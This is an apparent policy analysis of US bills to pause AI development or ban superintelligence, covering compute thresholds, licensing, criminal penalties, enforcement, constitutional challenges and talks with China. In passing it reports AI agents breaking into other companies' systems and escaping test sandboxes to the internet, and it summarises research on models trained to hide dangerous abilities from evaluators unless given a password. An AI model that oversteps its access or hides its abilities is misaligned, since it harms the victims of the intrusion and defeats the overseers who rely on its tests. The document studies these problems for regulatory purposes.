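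As Stan reports it, the threshold refers to the operations a system was "trained on" and doesn't distinguish between stages of training. Reinforcement learning is a kind of training, so a court would probably count it. A company might still argue that "trained" means only the main training run, because engineers often use the word that way. California's 2025 law on frontier AI avoids this problem by expressly counting fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications along with the original run. The sponsors of a new bill could copy that wording.

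Counting every stage of training could cover companies that make only small changes to an existing model. Llama 3.1, which anyone can download, took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train and is already far above the limit. A startup that spent a few thousand dollars training it to answer questions about plumbing might therefore need a charter. The European Commission's guidelines deal with this by generally treating a company that modifies a model as a new developer only if it adds more than a third of the original compute, which for Llama 3.1 would be about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

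A count of training operations can miss some ways of making a model more capable. A developer can give a finished model more computing time for each question, which is not training. It can also train a small model on examples written by a large one. The small model may then learn much of what the large one can do, although its own training took far less compute. The European guidelines count the compute used to produce such examples, but a regulator would have trouble finding out about that compute if the examples came from another company's model.

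### Why a fixed threshold weakens

The faster training methods improve, the sooner the threshold becomes outdated. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues, mostly at Epoch AI, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, which is nearly a threefold reduction each year. At exactly threefold, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> in a year and 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> in two, and would fall below the threshold about a month later.

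The halving time could be anywhere from five to fourteen months, so a tenfold reduction could take from less than a year and a half to almost four years. The estimate may also be out of date, because AI now does some of the research. In Cotra's calculation, methods have to improve three times as fast as before for Anthropic's overall progress to double. A threefold yearly reduction would then become 27-fold, and the threshold would fall tenfold in about eight months. Her calculation is rough and covers only one company, but it suggests that the older estimate is more likely to understate the pace of improvement than to overstate it.

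The pause might slow these improvements. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that many of the gains in efficiency came from methods that help large models much more than small ones. Companies that couldn't train large models would benefit less from such methods and would have trouble discovering new ones. But they would still have their data centers. A company with enough chips for one run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations could instead do a hundred runs just under the limit, and its researchers would work mostly on models of that size.

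Both bills provide a way to update the definition of "advanced" AI. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the department's secretary would have total authority to define the term and could adjust the threshold over time, as Wilkins reports. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill allows a new definition only if the secretary of energy proposes it in a rule and Congress approves, according to Congress Docket. That leaves the final decision to elected politicians, but the technology might change faster than they can vote.

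Drug law already lets an official decide what people need permission to do, with prison as a possible penalty, as the bill would. The attorney general can add a new drug to the list of controlled substances, and the Supreme Court upheld a faster version of that power in *Touby v. United States* (1991). A court would probably want the bill to give the secretary some principle for choosing the threshold, such as the danger posed by systems above it.

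The secretary could adjust the threshold, but the post would be vacant when the pause began. Nobody could lower the limit until the Senate confirmed a secretary or the president found a lawful temporary appointee. If that took two years, companies could legally train models that would have needed nearly ten times the permitted compute when the bill passed. The ban on precursor traits would cover some of these models, since it doesn't depend on compute, but a prosecutor would have to prove that a model had one of the traits.

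If the secretary kept lowering the threshold, the department would eventually be supervising universities and small businesses, which the original number was high enough to leave alone. To keep the threshold at the same level of ability, the secretary would have to cut it to a third of its previous value every year. After four years it would be about 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, less than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. A run of that size would cost about $170,000 at the chip speed and price used above. The secretary would eventually have to choose between letting more capable models go unregulated and regulating a large part of computer science.

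### When would the pause end?

Between announcing the bill and introducing it, the sponsors seem to have made the pause harder to end. In their September 3 summary, Sanders and Casar planned to end it when the new agency was "up and running" and had established clear rules and a process for reviewing models. In the introduced version, as Stan describes it, the department must be fully staffed. An agency can operate with vacancies, and hardly any department is ever without them, because people keep retiring and resigning. A court would probably ask whether the department had enough people to do its job, but an opponent of AI could sue to keep the pause in place until every vacancy was filled.

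Neither version includes a date, and earlier agencies are little help in estimating one. The Department of Homeland Security opened about two months after President George W. Bush signed the law creating it, but it was mostly a merger of 22 existing agencies. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is a closer comparison because Congress gave it a new job that powerful companies disliked. Congress created the bureau in July 2010, but Republican senators refused to confirm any director unless Congress changed the bureau's structure. The Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013.

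Writing the rules could take just as long. In 2009, the Government Accountability Office examined 16 federal rules and found that agencies had taken about four years on average to complete them, with times ranging from about one year to nearly 14. The AI department would have to write its rules with new staff, for a technology that changes every few months, while companies sued over the wording.

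An unlimited pause would delay whatever good the next models might do and leave companies unsure whether to keep their researchers and data centers. A president who wanted a permanent ban on advanced AI could also get one by never nominating a secretary. Courts can order an agency to stop delaying a rule, but they can't make a president nominate someone or senators vote.

The sponsors can reasonably reply that a fixed end date would reward delay. If the pause expired after two years with or without rules, the companies would do best to obstruct the department until then. Without a date, every month of obstruction would cost them money, so they would have a strong reason to want a working regulator. A president who wanted the United States to stay ahead in AI would also have a strong reason to want one.

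The problem with this reply is that those who want the pause to end soon may not care whether the rules are good. An administration that disliked the bill could hire quickly, appoint friends of the industry and publish one page of clear rules approving every application. The sponsors would do better to list in the bill what the rules must contain, such as tests for particular dangers and minimum security standards. They could also set a deadline after which the department had to decide each application individually under standards written into the law, even if its own rules were unfinished. That would give the pause an end without letting any company get a new model approved just by waiting.

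Congress would also need to decide what companies may do with their existing models during the pause. The press accounts describe a pause on development, so a company could presumably keep selling models it had already released. But fixing a model often means training it further. If users found a trick that made a chatbot explain how to build a bomb, the developer might want to retrain it that week, and a strict pause could make this illegal. The sponsors want the new agency to supervise such repairs, but the agency might not exist for most of the pause. An exception for repairs would solve this, as long as companies couldn't describe every improvement as a repair.

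### From charter to release

Once the pause ended, the company in the example could apply for its charter, which Wilkins compares to a permit. In return, it would have to give the secretary complete access to its digital and physical infrastructure, including its data centers. The department could then check the company's compute figures itself. Its legal right of access would put it in a far better position than METR was in at Anthropic. But the department would also hold every frontier developer's secrets, making it an obvious target for spies.

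The company would also have to submit a plan before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call. A company can't submit a plan before development if its model is already half-trained, so the rules would need to cover projects that the pause interrupted.

For new models, the plan could be the most useful part of the system, because a test for dangerous abilities comes too late if training has already produced them. Although a company can't say exactly what its model will be able to do, it can say how much compute it will use, how it will secure the computers and when it will stop to run tests. For example, the department could require a test each time the compute doubled and refuse to let training continue if the results were worse than the company had predicted.

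The final approval requirement may not cover a company's internal use of a system, since Roll Call reports only that the department must approve a system before public deployment. A model could then help build its successor before the department considered its release. The sponsors could close this gap by requiring approval for internal use too, as the ban on precursor traits does. The department would at least know about the model, since Sanders and Casar want it to monitor frontier systems at every stage.

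The effect of the approval rule would depend most on whether a developer had to prove its model safe or the department had to prove it dangerous. Anthropic's tests for biological risk, for example, no longer settle whether its models are safe. The department would have to refuse a model with such inconclusive results under the first standard and approve it under the second. The reported steps leave this choice to the department's rules, so a new secretary could make the system much stricter or looser without any change to the law.

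Reviews would also have to be fairly quick. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to finish a standard review of a new drug in ten months, and drugs don't go out of date in that time. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, after ten months another developer could train an equally capable model with 40% of the compute. A slow department would regularly approve models that were no longer worth releasing. OpenAI, by comparison, released Astra 27 days after warning about the model's hacking abilities.

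An advisory board of AI experts would give the department independent scientific and technical advice. The people who know most about frontier models have often worked for frontier developers, and many own shares in them, so the board would need strict rules on conflicts of interest. If its role is only to advise, the board also couldn't overrule the secretary. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm against the advice of its outside experts, three of whom resigned in protest. The public could see that the FDA had gone against their advice. An AI board could provide the same kind of check if it had to publish its advice.

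### Khanna's licensing agency

Khanna's bill would also create an agency to write safety rules and give permission, but it apparently has no general pause. Ordinary training could continue while the government set up the agency, and only models that improve themselves or alter their own controls would have to wait. The agency would license both training and deployment, according to Stan. A license to train could have much the same effect as the Sanders–Casar plan, because a company would need permission before it built anything dangerous.

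According to the reported summary, the agency's scope would be set by company instead of by compute, with a focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. This avoids the problem of the outdated threshold, but the list leaves out Meta, whose model broke into another company's systems in August, and any company founded later. The final bill will presumably need a general definition of a frontier developer, and Khanna may find that training compute is the easiest basis for it.

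Khanna also wants to place independent auditors at each frontier developer's offices, where they would answer directly to the agency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations its own inspectors at each nuclear plant. An inspector who is there every day can notice things a visitor wouldn't, such as a team that has started ignoring alerts. Khanna's auditors would apparently come from outside the government, so it matters who chooses and pays them. Companies pay the firms that audit their accounts, which gives those firms a reason not to upset their clients. If the agency assigned the auditors and collected their fees from the companies, the auditors would have less to fear from writing a critical report.

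The agency would also set standards for test environments, for air gaps (keeping a computer physically disconnected from other networks) and for kill switches. These standards address last summer's incidents more directly than a limit on compute. An inspector could have found the unintended internet access in Meta's and Anthropic's tests just by checking the connection. The agency would also regulate the advanced chips that the labs use. A large training run needs thousands of chips, which are easier to count than operations, so a register of their owners could show where such a run was possible.

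Khanna's most unusual requirement is that companies get extensive liability insurance before they release a model. An insurer that might have to pay for a break-in would want to inspect the company's security and would charge more if it was poor. Careful companies would therefore have lower costs, an incentive that fixed rules can't provide as neatly. Insurance works best for harms like those at Hugging Face, where there is a victim, a financial loss, and a reasonable chance of another incident that insurers can learn from.

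Requiring insurance works much worse for the "civilizational extinction risk" that Khanna says worries him, since nobody would be left to file a claim. Even for smaller disasters, insurers may have too little experience to set a price. When companies planned the first commercial nuclear plants in the 1950s, private insurers would cover each for only $60 million. In 1957 Congress promised up to $500 million more of public money per accident and limited the companies' liability. If insurers likewise refused to offer enough cover for AI, the requirement would act as a ban that nobody had voted for, or Congress would come under pressure to have taxpayers carry the risk.

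### Would approval favor large companies?

A common objection to licensing is that only big companies can afford it. The Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market think tank, made this argument in April about a different AI bill, from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. It conceded that established developers "may fare fine" under her bill's licensing and certification rules, but expected startups to do worse. The argument applies at least as well to a charter. If the paperwork, security and inspections cost $20 million, they would add 2% to the costs of a company that spends $1 billion on a model, but would more than double the costs of one that spends $14 million.

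The compute threshold is the best answer to this objection. Most startups build products on other companies' models or train small ones of their own, so they wouldn't need a charter. The answer is weaker if the secretary keeps lowering the threshold, or if a little extra training on a downloaded model counts as building an advanced system. Congress could also reduce the cost for small developers. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review most applications for new drugs, but it waives the fee for a small company's first application. A waiver wouldn't reduce the cost of security, though, since a dangerous model needs the same protection from theft whatever the size of the company that owns it.

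Casar defends regulation in general by arguing that AI companies shouldn't be the only ones to decide how much risk is acceptable. Voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry", he told reporters in September. Earlier that month, in a press release from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, he had called cutting-edge AI "less regulated than the average food truck". That comparison is a better argument for permits than for a pause. Cities require food trucks to have permits even if the cost discourages some good cooks, but they don't close every truck for an unknown period while they set up a health department.

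That closure could help the largest companies more than the charter would. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could keep selling the models they had already released, if those models were otherwise legal, while newcomers couldn't train competing ones. The longer the pause lasted, the more customers would settle on the existing products. Khanna's bill would restrict newcomers less at first, but they could find the insurance harder to get than the license, since insurers would have no track record to judge them by.

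## Penalties and how violations would be found

Under the Sanders–Casar bill, if a company trained its model without getting a charter, its executives could go to prison for up to 20 years and the company could cease to exist. In their September 3 summary, Sanders and Casar applied these penalties to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the pause or the prohibitions, so a violator could be punished without having built anything dangerous. The introduced bill kept the 20-year maximum, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

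| Penalty | Who would face it | For what |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 years in prison | Individuals | Violating or trying to get around the pause or the bans |
| Dissolution (the "corporate death penalty") | Companies | The same |
| Ten-year ban on working in the industry | Individual employees | Failing to comply with the department's charter |
| Destruction under the department's supervision | Owners of the system | Superintelligence |

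Cappelletti reports that the 20-year maximum applies "in some cases". Wilkins says it is for the worst offenders, and also reports the work bans. Gizmodo expects the people in charge to be the ones at risk of prison, but the ban on precursor traits applies to any person who develops, possesses, funds or deploys a forbidden system. That could include the engineer who ran the training and the investor who paid for it. Prosecutors would probably start with whoever approved the project.

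A ten-year work ban would end most research careers, though it sounds mild compared with a prison sentence. Someone who left the field in 2016 and came back today would have missed the whole history of large language models.

### Recklessness and intent

Reason objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Under the Model Penal Code, a 1962 text that many states have used to write their criminal laws, people act purposely if they want a result and knowingly if they are practically certain of it. They act recklessly if they are aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and take it anyway. Someone who should have noticed the risk but didn't is only negligent, and apparently wouldn't face prison under the bill.

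Suppose an executive approves a training run that is meant to make a model better at chemistry, and the finished model can also get around restrictions and hack into computers, which is a precursor trait. Her guilt would depend on what she knew when she approved the run:

- Tests on smaller versions showed no sign of the trait, and outside experts thought it was unlikely to appear. She was unlucky but not reckless.
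- Her staff estimated a 20% chance of the trait, and she went ahead because a rival was about to release a similar model. A jury could easily call that reckless.
- She thought the trait was very likely and told her staff not to test for it. Courts call this willful blindness and usually treat it as knowledge.
- She wanted the trait because security companies would pay for it. She violated the ban on purpose.

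An executive might learn only from test results that her company has built a prohibited system. Because the bill forbids possessing one, she may be committing a crime while she reads the results, unless the law gives her time to report it. If she deletes the model at once, a prosecutor might accuse her of destroying evidence. The sponsors could solve this by protecting any company that locks the model away and tells the department within a few days.

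A recklessness standard also protects people who are wrong about the facts much better than people who are wrong about the law. The executive might know that her model nearly doubles the pace of AI research but believe that this doesn't "greatly" accelerate it. Ignorance of the law is usually no defense, so her belief might not help if the court disagreed. Reason's objection is therefore most serious for the vaguest traits. A prosecutor could argue that the sponsors' press release about today's models had warned every AI executive.

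Supporters can reply that a law limited to intentional violations would be nearly useless, because hardly any executive intends to lose control of a model. That is a convincing reason to punish recklessness, but not necessarily with 20 years in prison. The federal maximum for involuntary manslaughter is eight years. If the 20-year maximum covers reckless violations, an executive could get a longer sentence than that for a model that hurt no one.

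Congress has sometimes gone further and let courts convict executives without proof that they meant to do wrong, but the punishments were light. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who had been fined $250 over rats in a company warehouse.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a state bill, uses the same dividing line for lawsuits. A developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report would be liable for critical harms only if it caused them "intentionally or recklessly". This is generous to developers, since it is easier to publish a protocol than to follow one. Sanders and Casar could adopt a stricter version that gives executives a defense if they followed a plan the department had accepted and promptly reported any surprises.

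### Dissolving a company

The "corporate death penalty" is a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business, according to MeriTalk. "Charter" here presumably means the document that creates a corporation, which a state usually issues, and not federal permission to build advanced AI. The penalty isn't new, since federal courts can already dissolve an enterprise under the 1970 anti-racketeering law.

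But it is very hard to reverse. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice after its staff shredded documents about the energy company Enron. The firm, which had about 28,000 employees in the United States, collapsed. Three years later, when little of the firm remained, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the trial judge had not properly explained to the jury what state of mind the crime required. A judge could easily make the same kind of mistake in the first trial under a new AI law.

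The penalty may also be too severe to use against the companies that matter most. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which also owns Google's search engine, Gmail and Android. Few prosecutors would try to dissolve the whole company over one illegal training run. Alphabet's lawyers would know this, so the penalty would deter Alphabet much less than a startup.

By contrast, the minimum fine in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill may be too low to deter a large company. Legisletter describes the fine of $1 million a day as "real enforcement teeth", but it comes to $365 million a year, which a company that spends billions on training could treat as a business expense. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide revenue for prohibited practices. A fine of that size would hurt Alphabet without shutting down its email service, so prosecutors would be more willing to seek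 it than a penalty that did.

### Khanna's offenses

Khanna's criminal penalties mostly concern acts that a prosecutor can date and prove. According to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, employees would face them for disabling safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, as would people who knowingly deploy an unauthorized system. If records show who turned off logging and when, the jury doesn't have to decide what the model could do. A manager who ordered the employee to turn it off would be equally guilty, because federal law treats someone who commands a crime like the person who commits it.

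The offense of disabling safeguards needs an exception for cyberattack tests, because companies run these tests with reduced safeguards. The offense also might not cover a model that turned off its own logging, because no employee would have disabled anything. Khanna's bill would ban such a model, but it would also have to make a person responsible for the model.

Deploying an AI model that "destroys civilian populations" would become a crime against humanity. In international law, this term covers acts such as murder committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians by someone who knows about the attack. A company that carelessly released a model that then killed thousands of people would probably not fit that definition. Congress could write a broader one, but it would add little deterrence. Anyone who deliberately used AI for mass murder would already face life in prison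 or execution, and people who release a model carelessly don't expect it to cause mass deaths.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Senator Bernie Sanders's office defended the 20-year maximum as "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". The closest equivalent crime under the Atomic Energy Act, knowingly taking part in the unauthorized development of an atomic weapon, carries a harsher sentence of 25 years to life in prison.

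The act sets lower penalties for breaking its licensing rules. Willfully operating a reactor without a license carries up to ten years in prison, or up to life if the offender meant to injure the United States or help a foreign country. The 20-year figure appears in a separate federal law, which bans helping the nuclear weapons program of a terrorist organization or a state that sponsors terrorism.

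The sponsors are therefore roughly right about the length of the prison sentences, but their comparison leaves out that the AI bill also covers recklessness, while all of these nuclear offenses require the person to act knowingly or willfully.

Nuclear material is much easier to measure than a model's abilities. Inspectors can weigh uranium and test how enriched it is. A plant that makes ordinary reactor fuel enriches uranium to about 5%, while weapons typically use about 90%. The plant's operators can check the level as they go, so nobody makes weapons-grade uranium by accident. But an AI company can train a model for one purpose and learn only afterward what else it can do, sometimes because a customer found instructions that brought out the ability.

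Destroying a model is also less certain than confiscating uranium. Inspectors who take away 25 kilograms of uranium leave the owner with that much less, but the department could watch a company delete its superintelligence and still not know whether somebody had kept a copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

The nuclear comparison works better for equipment. Large data centers, like enrichment plants, are expensive and use a lot of power, so a regulator can find them and track what they are used for.

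### How would anyone find out?

Long prison sentences do little to deter people who don't expect to be caught. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed decades of research on deterrence in 2013 and concluded that the certainty of being caught matters more than the severity of the punishment. The new department would have access to companies' data centers and their plans for new models. How it would use this access to catch violators has to be inferred from technical research and from how other regulators work.

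Inspectors could start with computing records. A secret month-long run at the compute threshold, on 10,000 H100 chips, would draw roughly 14 megawatts with cooling, as much as 11,000 American homes. A company with no other computers would struggle to hide that, but in a data center with 100,000 chips, the run would use only a tenth of them. From outside, it might look the same as chips answering customers' questions.

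In the 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed using the chips themselves to check how companies train AI models. Each chip would occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model it was training, and the company would keep a full record of how it trained its models. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, then repeat parts of the training to see whether the company's record was accurate.

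Inspectors could find a secret run by checking a small sample of chips. If the run used a tenth of the chips and left a fingerprint on each one it used, checking *n* chips would have about a 1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup> chance of finding it, which reaches 99% at 44 chips. If the company used only one chip in a hundred, the run would take ten times as long, and inspectors could still have a 99% chance of finding it by checking about 460 chips.

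Shavit's method depends on chips whose logs the owner can't alter. It also detects large training runs rather than forbidden abilities, so a company could add such an ability to a legal model with a little further training on a few chips. Inspectors would have to test the model to notice.

A test that reveals a forbidden ability is good evidence of a violation, but a test that finds nothing is much weaker evidence of compliance. Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that a developer can train a model to hide dangerous knowledge unless the user enters a password. The same year, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues found that further training on a few good examples often brought out abilities hidden this way. Inspectors should therefore be able to train a model they suspect, as well as question it. The law would need to exempt inspectors from a ban on developing and possessing forbidden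 systems, because the ban might otherwise apply to their work.

Employees will often know about a violation before any inspector does, just as one of OpenAI's teams noticed forbidden internet access weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. But the Sanders–Casar penalties would give employees strong reasons to keep quiet. Someone who helped train an illegal model might have to confess to a crime to report it, and if the company were dissolved, she would lose her shares and her colleagues would lose their jobs.

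Congress could offer immunity and a reward to the first person who comes forward. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. That model suits fines better than the corporate death penalty, because a company facing dissolution may have little left after paying its creditors.

### Constitutional challenges

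The first defendants would probably challenge the law itself. Courts have not ruled on a ban like the ones proposed, and most of the relevant scholarship concerns older laws or AI in general, so any prediction about the bills is an inference.

Due process requires a criminal law to give people fair notice of what it forbids and to limit arbitrary enforcement. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down on these grounds a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving a "serious potential risk" of injury. The clause made judges imagine an ordinary version of each crime and guess how risky it was. A defendant could argue that the phrase "could lead to" superintelligence is even vaguer, because a judge would have to imagine a machine that nobody has built.

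The government would answer that a jury can examine what a real model does. *Johnson* left room for laws that apply words like "substantial risk" to a person's actual conduct. The court has also been more tolerant of vague rules for businesses, which can hire lawyers and ask the regulator for advice, but less tolerant when the penalty is criminal. The hacking trait would probably survive a vagueness challenge, since breaking into a computer is a familiar idea. A prosecution that relied on "greatly accelerate" would be much riskier for the government, at least until the department published a test.

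Vagueness arguments are stronger when a law also threatens free speech, as the legal scholar Anthony Amsterdam described in an influential 1960 article. AI companies would have some basis for claiming that these bans threaten speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that computer code is speech. It still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. The government would defend the AI bans in the same way.

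The First Amendment case for protecting a model's parameters is weaker than the case for protecting a program that people write and read. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, argued in Lawfare in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute a model's parameters. Scholars disagree more about a model's output. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that the First Amendment should protect it, largely because users have a right to receive it and to use it in their own speech. Peter Salib argued in 2024 that it should not be protected, because nobody is communicating when a model generates text. He also warned that protecting the output could make safety laws very hard to defend in court.

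This dispute matters most for one precursor trait, the ability to deceive humans. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and a majority of the justices agreed that the First Amendment protects some lies. A ban on programs that can write convincing lies is therefore closer to a restriction on speech than a ban on programs that can break into computers. The government could reply that it objects to the ability to deceive, regardless of what the lies are about.

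Companies could also object that the law punished them for models they had trained legally. The Constitution forbids Congress to punish acts that were legal at the time, but possession continues after a law takes effect. In *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), the Supreme Court let Georgia seize liquor that a man had bought before the state banned possession. The government would have a better case if the AI law gave owners time to comply.

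Supervised destruction raises a different due process problem, because the government usually has to offer a hearing before it takes someone's property, except in an emergency. In 1908 the Supreme Court ruled that Chicago could destroy rotten poultry without holding a hearing first, since the owner could sue afterward. A model doesn't spoil like food, so the department could keep it on a disconnected computer until a judge had heard the case. The sponsors might not accept that for a superintelligence, because they would want nobody to keep one, including the government.

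## China and the search for an international ban

Critics object that a ban in the United States would only change who builds superintelligence. American courts could imprison executives in the United States but would have little hope of getting hold of those at Chinese AI companies such as DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou. Daniel Castro of ITIF said on the day of the announcement that the bill would "hand Beijing a strategic advantage". He argued that China would not stop just because the United States did, and that a decisive Chinese lead would harm the American economy and national security without removing the dangers of AI. Gary Marcus, who would accept a pause, also opposes a permanent ban by the United States alone. Trump expressed the same worry when he said that whoever wins superintelligence wins.

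The objection holds only if China would carry on after the United States stopped, China could reach superintelligence fairly soon, and a world where China got there alone would be worse than one where both countries raced.

### Would China carry on?

If the US banned superintelligence, Chinese companies would probably keep trying to build it unless their government stopped them. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, called artificial superintelligence his company's ultimate goal.

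The government's aims are less clear. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about getting AI into factories, hospitals and offices. Official safety guidance from the next month lists loss of human control among AI's risks. When Xi Jinping visited Washington this September, he said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it threatens humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

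Statements like Xi's are easy to make, and China is also competing hard. Asia Times (2026) reported that in July it formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South. But the Chinese government can stop a company quickly when it wants to. In November 2020, two days before trading was due to start, it halted the financial company Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the largest in history.

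Castro is therefore probably right that China wouldn't adopt a ban just because the United States did. That doesn't mean China would refuse a deal binding both countries, which the sponsors hope to get.

### How close is China?

Early this year, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The best Chinese models are still some months behind. These comparisons cover only released models, and the leading American companies have stronger unreleased ones, so the real gap may be larger.

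If the gap is seven months and the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill lasts two years, Chinese companies that kept up their present pace would catch up after seven months and end the pause 17 months ahead. At half that pace, they would catch up after 14 months and end it five months ahead.

Chinese companies might well slow down during an American pause, because part of their progress comes from studying American models and there would be no new ones to copy. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. But nobody knows how much of the Chinese companies' progress depends on copying.

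China could benefit from those two years without building superintelligence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the American lead is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If Chinese models became better at hacking than any model American companies could legally train, American hospitals and banks would be in danger long before anyone built superintelligence. The competition argument is therefore stronger against the pause than against the permanent ban, though critics usually present it the other way around.

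China's limited access to advanced chips is the main reason to doubt that it could reach superintelligence soon. The most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy with a license is the H200, Nvidia's second-tier model. Bessent said that they have ordered few because China is trying to build its own supply, and that Chinese chips are "probably many years behind". He was defending his government's policy, so he had a reason to make it sound effective. On November 16 the Commerce Department also restricted access to advanced chips in overseas data centers, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. The new restriction implies that renting had been a useful way around the earlier restrictions.

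A shortage of chips slows research as well as training. In Cotra's simple model of AI research, a company with as much labor as its rival but only a quarter of the computing power for experiments makes discoveries half as fast. But DeepSeek-V3 shows that a company can do a lot with limited computing power. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a country with a tenth of the computing power could match a fixed American level in about two years. Chip controls can delay China, but they can't keep it behind indefinitely if the United States stops advancing.

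Trump's claim that the United States leads "by a lot" also weakens the case for urgency. If he is right, the country could pause briefly without losing its lead. The objection about China is most convincing if the lead is only a few months, as published estimates suggest.

### Is a Chinese lead worse than a race?

If nobody can control a superintelligence, it hardly matters which country builds it. How to weigh the danger of Chinese control against the danger that nobody has control depends partly on how much an American ban would reduce the chance that anyone builds a superintelligence.

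The figures below are invented. They are based on the assumptions that one superintelligence in five causes a catastrophe and that, in a race, the United States builds superintelligence first three times in four.

| Outcome | Both countries race | Only the United States stops |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligence | 40% | 70% |
| Superintelligence causes a catastrophe | 12% | 6% |
| China controls a safe superintelligence | 12% | 24% |
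| The United States controls a safe superintelligence | 36% | 0% |

Here the ban cuts the chance of catastrophe by 6 percentage points and raises the chance of Chinese control by 12. Leaving aside the benefits of an American superintelligence, the ban is worthwhile if a catastrophe would be more than twice as bad as Chinese control. Most people who take extinction seriously would accept that it would be.

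But if an American ban raised the chance that nobody builds superintelligence to only 50%, because China was close behind, catastrophe would be 10% likely and Chinese control 40% likely. The catastrophe would then have to be 14 times as bad as Chinese control to justify the ban. Someone who agrees with Sanders about the danger of superintelligence could therefore still oppose banning it in only one country.

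The risk of a catastrophe could also change, because Chinese companies with no American rival might take more time over safety, or might take less care than American companies would have. Either way, an agreement that stopped both countries would reduce both dangers, so even supporters of the competition argument have a reason to want one.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed at their May summit to start talks on AI, the first under this administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Xi visited the United States from September 23 to 25, arriving the day Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. Roll Call reported that Sanders urged Trump to discuss a ban on superintelligence with Xi.

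The visit produced a much more modest agreement. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh among China's items. The countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

The two governments used different names for their dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council announcing an "AI Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. The confusion would matter in talks about a ban, because negotiators would need a word for the systems they wanted to prohibit. After the leaders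 met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but had not gone into a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Bessent wants an incident channel through which each government would quickly warn the other if one of its own models is involved in something serious. Public statements don't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A government can't pass on a warning it hasn't received. Last summer OpenAI apparently learned of its own agents' break-in only after Hugging Face disclosed it. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Washington would have had nothing to report for days. Both countries would need to require their companies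 to report incidents domestically before the channel could be of much use.

In Shenzhen the leaders agreed on what BigGo Finance called "minimum guardrails". Bessent said one of them was that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved. This goes further than the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Before the meeting, Bessent had also said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

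None of these commitments limits how capable an AI system either country may build. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. CBS News reported that analysts still valued the working groups, which could keep disputes from escalating. The same officials could later negotiate limits, but nothing announced so far requires them to. Trump and Xi will meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

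### What the bills would do abroad

The Sanders–Casar bill would require the new Department of Artificial Intelligence to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence, Roll Call reported. In their September 3 summary, Sanders and Casar also listed export controls and coordination with allies as ways to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence "anywhere in the world".

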